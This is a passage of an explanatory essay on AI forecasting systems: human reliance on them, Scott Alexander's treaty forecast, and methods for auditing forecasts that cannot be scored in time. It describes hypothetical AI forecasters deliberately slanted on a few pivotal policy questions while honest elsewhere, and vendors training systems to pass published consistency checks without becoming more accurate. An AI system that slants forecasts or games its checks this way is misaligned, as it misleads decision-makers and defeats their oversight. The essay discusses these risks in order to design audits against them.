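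The study tested film trivia rather than forecasting, and its design can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. But forecasters also need to recognise when they don't know, which for them usually means staying close to the base rate. A fluent explanation could tempt them to move further from it than the evidence justifies.

Overruling the AI more often wouldn't necessarily help. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people who overrode AI advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. Adding explanations and a breakdown of the advice raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

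How people work with the AI may also matter. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot in which people forecast live Polymarket questions with or without a language model.

| How people worked | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
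| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The four models scored an average of 0.055 on their own, and the market price scored 0.035. The people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had said 50% every time. An analyst who writes down her own probability first runs the same risk, because she may then use the AI to defend it. Fixing the weight she gives the AI's answer before she sees it would protect against this.

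The pilot can't show that any style of working causes good forecasts. Ming classified people after seeing how they worked, and two of the groups had only nine members. People also worked in teams of three, so their results weren't independent. The people who reasoned with the AI scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well anyway.

### The treaty forecast

Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's forecast was 1% and Preseen's was 2.2%. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that his movement had recently gone "all in" on making such a treaty happen. He had an "uh oh" moment when he saw the forecasts, but he didn't accept them.

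One of his reasons was that the question differs from those AI forecasters have proved themselves on, such as who will win the next election. He was confident they would beat the average person on long-term or very strange questions, but less sure they would beat the smart people his readers trust. His other reason was that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the systems the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

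The human record supports Alexander's caution about unusual, long-range questions, because good forecasters have shown their skill mainly on questions that closed within months. Lange's rule would also allow him to hold back, because the question is outside the systems' proven range.

But a strange question is outside Alexander's proven range as well as the AI's. In the formula, the weight on the AI doesn't change if both error spreads double and the correlation stays the same. Alexander should be less certain of the combined forecast, but he should give his own view more weight only if he has reason to think that strange questions reduce the AI's accuracy more than his.

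Even if Alexander gave the AI forecast only as much weight as his own, his probability would fall a long way. He didn't state one, but suppose it was 10% and he took 1.5% as the AI forecast. Averaging the two in log-odds gives 4%. To stay close to 10%, he would have to give the AI forecast almost no weight. But the agreement among the AI systems should add little to his confidence in their forecast, since they may use similar models and draw on the same articles.

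His claim about AI experts is harder to judge because he gives no figures. Recent events offer some support. An AI won the summer Metaculus Cup, which forecasters had not expected, and the trend-followers Alexander cites were about right on when AI would match the best people. But this is a very small sample, and if AI keeps improving faster than most people expect, anyone who always bets on rapid progress will look skilled on every related question.

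Expertise in predicting what AI will be able to do also doesn't automatically carry over to predicting what two governments will sign. Alexander's best argument would be that the two are connected, since AI advancing faster than the forecasting systems expect may frighten governments into an unprecedented agreement.

Alexander could test this by asking the systems for the chance of a treaty with and without a major AI crisis. Suppose they said 10% with a crisis and 1% without, and put the chance of a crisis at 5%, for an overall forecast of about 1.5%. If he accepted their view of diplomacy but thought a crisis was 50% likely, his forecast would be 5.5%. The disagreement would then be about AI progress, where his argument about experts is relevant. If the systems gave the treaty almost no chance even after a crisis, the disagreement would be about diplomacy, and his argument would be much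 weaker.

Working towards a treaty could still be worthwhile even if the forecasts are right. The question covers only a treaty with one kind of verification, so the chance of some other useful agreement could be higher. A donor also needs to know how much the work would raise the chance of a treaty. Raising it from 1% to 2% might be worth a great deal if the treaty would prevent a disaster.

A low forecast for the treaty could help make itself true, as could a published forecast that a bank will fail. If donors gave up on the treaty because an AI put its chances at 1%, those chances would probably fall.

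Alexander therefore has some grounds for giving a figure a few times higher than the AI's, but not for dismissing the forecasts. Anyone can call an unwelcome question unusual, so a ministry could list in advance the kinds of question on which it will give the AI less weight.

### What people would lose by no longer forecasting

If AI becomes better than people at forecasting, an office may stop asking its analysts for forecasts. Lange warns that experts who always defer may lose the skills they need to notice when a system has gone wrong.

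The best evidence comes from education. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. According to the study, calculators and search engines didn't cause a similar decline, possibly because they take over a narrow task and leave the reasoning to the student. Students can hand the reasoning to generative AI too. Experienced analysts may be less vulnerable than students, but new ones also learn by making forecasts and finding out where they went wrong, and copying the AI would teach them only about its mistakes.

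The office would also lose dissent, which would make its forecasts somewhat less accurate. Suppose a ministry has 20 analysts, each with an error spread of 1.0, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another. The AI's errors have a spread of 0.6 and are uncorrelated with the analysts' errors.

| What the ministry does | Weight on the AI | Spread of combined errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 100% | 0.60 |
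| Has each analyst combine her view with the AI's, then averages the results | 74% | 0.47 |
| Averages the analysts' own views, then combines that with the AI's | 48% | 0.42 |

An analyst working alone does best to give the AI's forecast a weight of 74%, but that is too high for the ministry as a whole. Averaging the analysts' own forecasts cancels many of their individual errors, so the average deserves more weight than any one analyst's forecast. Analysts who defer sensibly to the AI can therefore make the ministry's forecast worse, unless the ministry collects their views before they see the AI's forecast.

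In practice the analysts would probably share some of the AI's errors, so including their forecasts would help less. Evidence that AI makes people's forecasts too alike is also limited. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this in their 2023 trial and didn't consistently find that the group became less accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows. A lone dissenter may therefore be worth keeping even if her record is mediocre.

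Finally, human forecasts provide a benchmark for changes in an AI forecaster's accuracy. Suppose the AI's Brier score worsens from 0.12 one year to 0.16 the next. The system may have got worse, or the second year may have been harder to predict. If people answered the same questions as the AI each year and their scores worsened by a similar amount, a harder year is the more likely explanation.

That comparison works only if the people forecast without AI, and de Neufville says top human forecasters already use it for research and analysis. A ministry could pay a small group to forecast a random sample of questions without AI. The group wouldn't have to beat the AI, but its members and methods would have to stay much the same from year to year.

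## How to check forecasts that cannot be scored in time

A group of people forecasting without AI can show whether an AI forecaster is getting worse on average, but it is much less likely to catch one that is accurate on almost everything and wrong on the few questions that matter most.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions for a ministry. It gives the best possible forecast on 990 of them, but its forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on the other ten, which decide large policy choices. This error raises the expected Brier score on each of the ten by 0.20², or 0.04, and the average over all 1,000 questions by 0.0004.

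No ordinary test would detect that. If the system and its rival typically differ by eight points, the standard sample-size formula for comparing forecasters shows that a test would need about 260,000 questions. An auditor who looked only at the pivotal questions would need fewer, but if the true chance is 50% and the system gives 70%, that is still about 200, and the ministry has ten.

Those ten forecasts could still be expensive. In the earlier example, moving emergency supplies costs $4 million and makes sense only if the chance of fighting is above 40%. If the forecast is 50% but the true chance is 30%, the ministry will move the supplies, at an expected loss of $1 million.

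The slant could be deliberate, if the system's owner wants a particular decision, or commercial, if clients prefer a vendor whose forecasts suit them. Astral Codex Ten also suggests that bias could enter accidentally through training text, and that developers might disagree about how to prevent it. The ministry sees the same 50% in every case, so its checks shouldn't depend on proving a motive. The cause matters mainly for deciding where to look. Deliberate and commercial slants are most likely where the owner has something to gain, while bias from training text could affect any subject, and several rival models at once.

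### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass some standard tests. *Calibeating* describes a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, who showed that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) give an example in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*. A tester compares a forecaster's average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, she says 100% whenever her forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 100 days her average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of rainy days.

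A stricter tester would catch her by checking how often it rained when she said 100%. Foster and Vohra's forecaster can pass that test too by partly randomising her forecasts.

Olszewski and Sandroni proved a much more general result. Suppose a test is very likely to pass anyone who knows the true chances, and depends only on their forecasts and the outcomes so far. Then someone who knows how the test works but nothing about the events can pass it with almost the same probability, however much data there is. A fixed pass mark, such as a Brier score below 0.15, would fail many ignorant forecasters, but also a real expert whenever the events were close to coin tosses.

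This result shows that such behavior is possible, but it doesn't show that any AI forecaster behaves this way. It does mean a buyer shouldn't treat a pass on an absolute standard as proof of knowledge.

One option is to ask for forecasts that are conditional on events that haven't happened yet, such as the chance of rain on Wednesday if it rains on Tuesday. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate. Tests of this kind require a forecast in advance for every possible history. For just 20 successive yes/no events, that is 1,048,575 forecasts, or about $8.4 million at $8 each. A ministry could instead collect and seal a few hundred conditional forecasts. It would lose the mathematical guarantee, but the vendor would find it harder to invent a convenient explanation later.

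Paying forecasters by results doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) discusses contracts that every informed forecaster would accept and an uninformed one would reject. No such contract exists if expertise means already knowing which model is correct.

### Why a second forecaster helps

Comparing forecasters with one another avoids much of this difficulty. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check forecasts against outcomes on the occasions when, for example, one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise on both 40% and 30% of those occasions, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster will fail. They prove that a forecaster who knows the true chances will pass. If such a forecaster is taking the test, another who doesn't know the true chances will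 fail in all but a mathematically small set of cases.

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a test that works like a reputation, in that each outcome changes one forecaster's standing relative to another's. If one forecaster says 70% and the other says 50%, the first's relative standing is multiplied by 1.4 if the event happens and by 0.6 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70% on every question, the first is typically ahead by about 140 to 1 after 60 questions. Metaculus's head-to-head score is based on the same ratio, so its tournaments already use this idea.

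These tests can't always pick a winner. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On Comparison of Experts*, explain that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test either identifies the informed expert or finds that the other forecaster's predictions were close to the expert's. They also show that a test that never picks the wrong expert must sometimes give no verdict. If neither forecaster knows much, the winner may only be the less ignorant of the two.

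The tests above still need outcomes, so a ministry should have at least two independent forecasters, whose forecasts it can compare on the day it gets them.

Suppose the ministry gives the 1,000 questions to a second, honest system, for $8,000. When the first system's forecasts are also honest, the gaps between the two systems follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of eight points. If the ministry investigates every gap above 16 points, it should expect to check about 45 of the 990 honest forecasts and seven of the ten slanted ones.

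The ministry can do better by listing the ten pivotal questions in advance. The first system's forecasts on those questions would average about 20 points higher than the second's, while chance alone would rarely produce an average gap above five. The ministry could discover the problem in a day instead of waiting for 200 outcomes. It still wouldn't know which system was slanted, so it would need to examine the reasons given for the forecasts or consult a third system.

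### Do the forecasts fit together?

An auditor can also compare a system's forecasts with one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, note that a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, the auditor knows before the tournament that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though not which one.

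Opposite events must also have probabilities that add up to 100%, and conditional forecasts must agree with unconditional ones. Suppose the ministry asks the slanted system four questions about the border:

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Will peace talks collapse? | 25% |
| Will fighting break out if they collapse? | 75% |
| Will fighting break out if they don't? | 15% |
| Will fighting break out? | 50% |

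The first three answers imply that the chance of fighting is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15%, or 30%. The system's direct answer is 20 points higher. If it offered to trade at these probabilities, someone could make a guaranteed profit of 20 cents by betting against fighting at 50 cents and hedging with the other three contracts.

The four forecasts would be consistent if the system put the chance of the talks collapsing at 58%, so consistency checks can't catch a slant shared by all the related forecasts. But the slant would then affect the forecast of whether the talks collapse, and that outcome may be known much sooner.

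In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent models are more accurate. They ran ten kinds of check on eight language models, some with different prompts, and measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. They calculated how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting-site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
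|---|---|---|
| Conditional events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposite events | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general exam did, which suggests that much of the relationship may just reflect models' general ability. The conditional check predicted accuracy much better on both sets of questions, so it deserves the most weight, although the evidence comes from a small group of 2024 models.

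But making a model more consistent may not make its forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies. It did better on the checks it was adjusted for, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A system that answers 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, serious violations on opposite events fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A vendor could therefore train its system to pass published checks without improving its forecasts, so an auditor should choose new checks each time.

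Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that an auditor can check a set of probabilities for every possible inconsistency without knowing any outcomes. Passing this check shows only that the probabilities fit some coherent view of the world, and that view could be badly wrong.

Consistency results also depend on whether the auditor asks related questions in one chat or in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on related ForecastBench questions. In separate chats, almost every model broke each consistency rule in more than half the scenarios. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30. This difference may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models highly consistent when it compared their probabilities for different outcomes of the same event. A model that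 can see its earlier answers can make later ones agree with them, so separate chats are the harder test. Some of the extra inconsistency in separate chats will be random variation between runs, which an auditor can reduce by averaging several runs.

Even an excellent system may occasionally make severe errors. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It was usually consistent, but in a few positions, rotating or mirroring the board, which should make no difference, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. A deliberate search found up to nine times as many of these failures as random sampling. An auditor of forecasts should also search deliberately, concentrating on the questions where an error would do the most damage.

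Consistency checks also have trouble with forecasts that affect the events they predict. A bank's chance of failing might be 5% if the forecaster publishes 5%, but 90% if it publishes 90%. Either forecast could then be consistent with the forecaster's other forecasts.

### Checking sources and milestones

FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and its forecast came with 212 sources. If a tenth of them didn't support what the system claimed, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

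Accurate citations can still give a one-sided picture. According to Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch's system cited 50 years of failed vaccine efforts, the project's tight timetable and the difficulty of getting people to use nasal sprays regularly for a mild illness. An auditor could confirm all of this without learning what the system left out or why these facts imply 7% rather than 15%. She could ask another system for the best opposing evidence, and she could remove an important source and rerun the forecast. If the number doesn't change, that source probably mattered less than the explanation suggested.

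The system's output also included the caveat that the US has no routine nationwide count of colds. Without one, it may be hard to tell even in 2040 whether the forecast was right.

Milestones offer earlier evidence about long-range forecasts. Suppose one system gives a 7% chance that infections will halve by 2040 and another gives 30%. They also give 20% and 60% chances, respectively, that a promising product will reach a late-stage trial by 2029. If it does, the result favours the second system by three to one, and if it doesn't, the first by two to one. One milestone is weak evidence, but ten unrelated ones could be strong evidence. The main weakness is that a system could be right about every trial and still be wrong about how much a successful product would reduce infections.

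An auditor can also check whether revisions to long-range forecasts tend to go in one direction. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions, because they should already have allowed for anything they expect to learn. If 100 unrelated forecasts for 2040 rise by an average of five points within two years, the original forecasts were probably too low. But a single shock, such as a pandemic, could move many of them at once. A system that never revised its forecasts would also pass this check.

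### When the second opinion comes from the same model

FutureSearch's forecast of 7% was close to Preseen's 8.8%, but two systems built on the same general model may agree because they make the same mistake.

Suppose 15 of the 20 points of slant in the ministry's case come from the underlying model, which the second system also uses. The average gap on the ten pivotal questions then shrinks from 20 points to five, which could easily be chance. Buying more systems of the same kind hardly helps, because five systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

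That correlation is hard to measure because two perfect forecasters would both give 70% to an event that then didn't happen, and would appear to share an error. A better method is to measure how far each system's forecast is from a third forecast, such as that of the Metaculus Pros, and check whether both differ from it in the same direction.

The ministry should at least ask vendors which models they use and choose systems from different developers. These systems may still have learned from much of the same text, so the small group of people forecasting without AI should also answer the pivotal questions.

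### Can prediction markets referee?

Astral Codex Ten proposes letting prediction markets settle disagreements between AI forecasters. This is a good approach for events that trade in a busy market and whose outcomes will be known soon, because owners of biased systems would lose money.

Markets are less useful for distant events. Suppose a contract on an event in 2040 costs 7 cents and a trader knows it is worth 10. If she buys it and waits 14 years, her expected return is about 2.6% a year. She would do better earning 4% elsewhere, so the price may stay wrong unless the market pays interest on her money.

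The referee also loses its independence if the same AI systems set the price. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but systems built on one slanted model give 50%. If the price equals the average forecast weighted by how much money each trader has, it depends on who holds the money:

| Share of money behind the slanted systems | Market price | How far the slanted forecast is from the price |
|---|---|---|
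| 0% | 30% | 20 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 80% | 46% | 4 points |
| 100% | 50% | 0 points |

If 80% of the money in a market backs a badly slanted forecast, the forecast looks almost right because the market price is close to it. The market can correct itself only when contracts pay out. If everyone bets by the Kelly rule and ten such questions are settled, the honest traders' share of the money typically rises from 20% to 36%, and the price on the next question falls from 46% to 43%. The owners of the slanted systems lose little on other questions if the systems forecast those honestly. Questions that never pay out, such as what would have happened under a rejected policy, don't correct the market at all.

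Someone could also deliberately push the price to a misleading level. In the thin market described earlier, where a buyer pays the final price for every contract, raising the price from 30 to 50 cents would take 20,000 contracts. If nobody traded against the buyer, she would pay 50 cents each for contracts worth 30 cents and expect to lose $4,000, which is very little compared with a $4 million decision. Additional informed traders would make this harder, unless they all used the same slanted model.

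A ministry can still use the price as one more opinion, but it should first collect sealed forecasts from independent systems and people who haven't seen it. Forecasters who have seen the price may repeat it instead of checking it.

### Who could run the checks, and who pays

Most of these checks are cheap. For 100 pivotal questions, with three related questions each, two outside systems would make a total of 800 forecasts for $6,400. Repeating that every month would cost $76,800 a year. Paying people to choose the questions, investigate disagreements and forecast without AI would probably cost much more.

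A national audit office could do this for government departments, and a financial regulator could do it for forecasts about banks. Organisations such as Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and Bright Line Watch already collect forecasts on public questions and could add consistency checks.

The forecaster's owner shouldn't choose and pay the auditor, because the auditor would then have a reason to please the owner. A ministry has a similar conflict if the forecasts concern its own projects. A parliament could fund the audit office directly, and a regulator could charge every vendor a fee and appoint the auditors itself. Forecasts that anyone can read help many people who would never pay to have them checked, so public money or charitable grants make more sense for auditing those.

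The auditor would need to know which model each system uses, when the vendor changes it and what the owner stands to gain from the forecasts. It should also mix the pivotal questions with routine ones and keep its list private until it has the answers, because an owner who knew the list could take special care over those questions.
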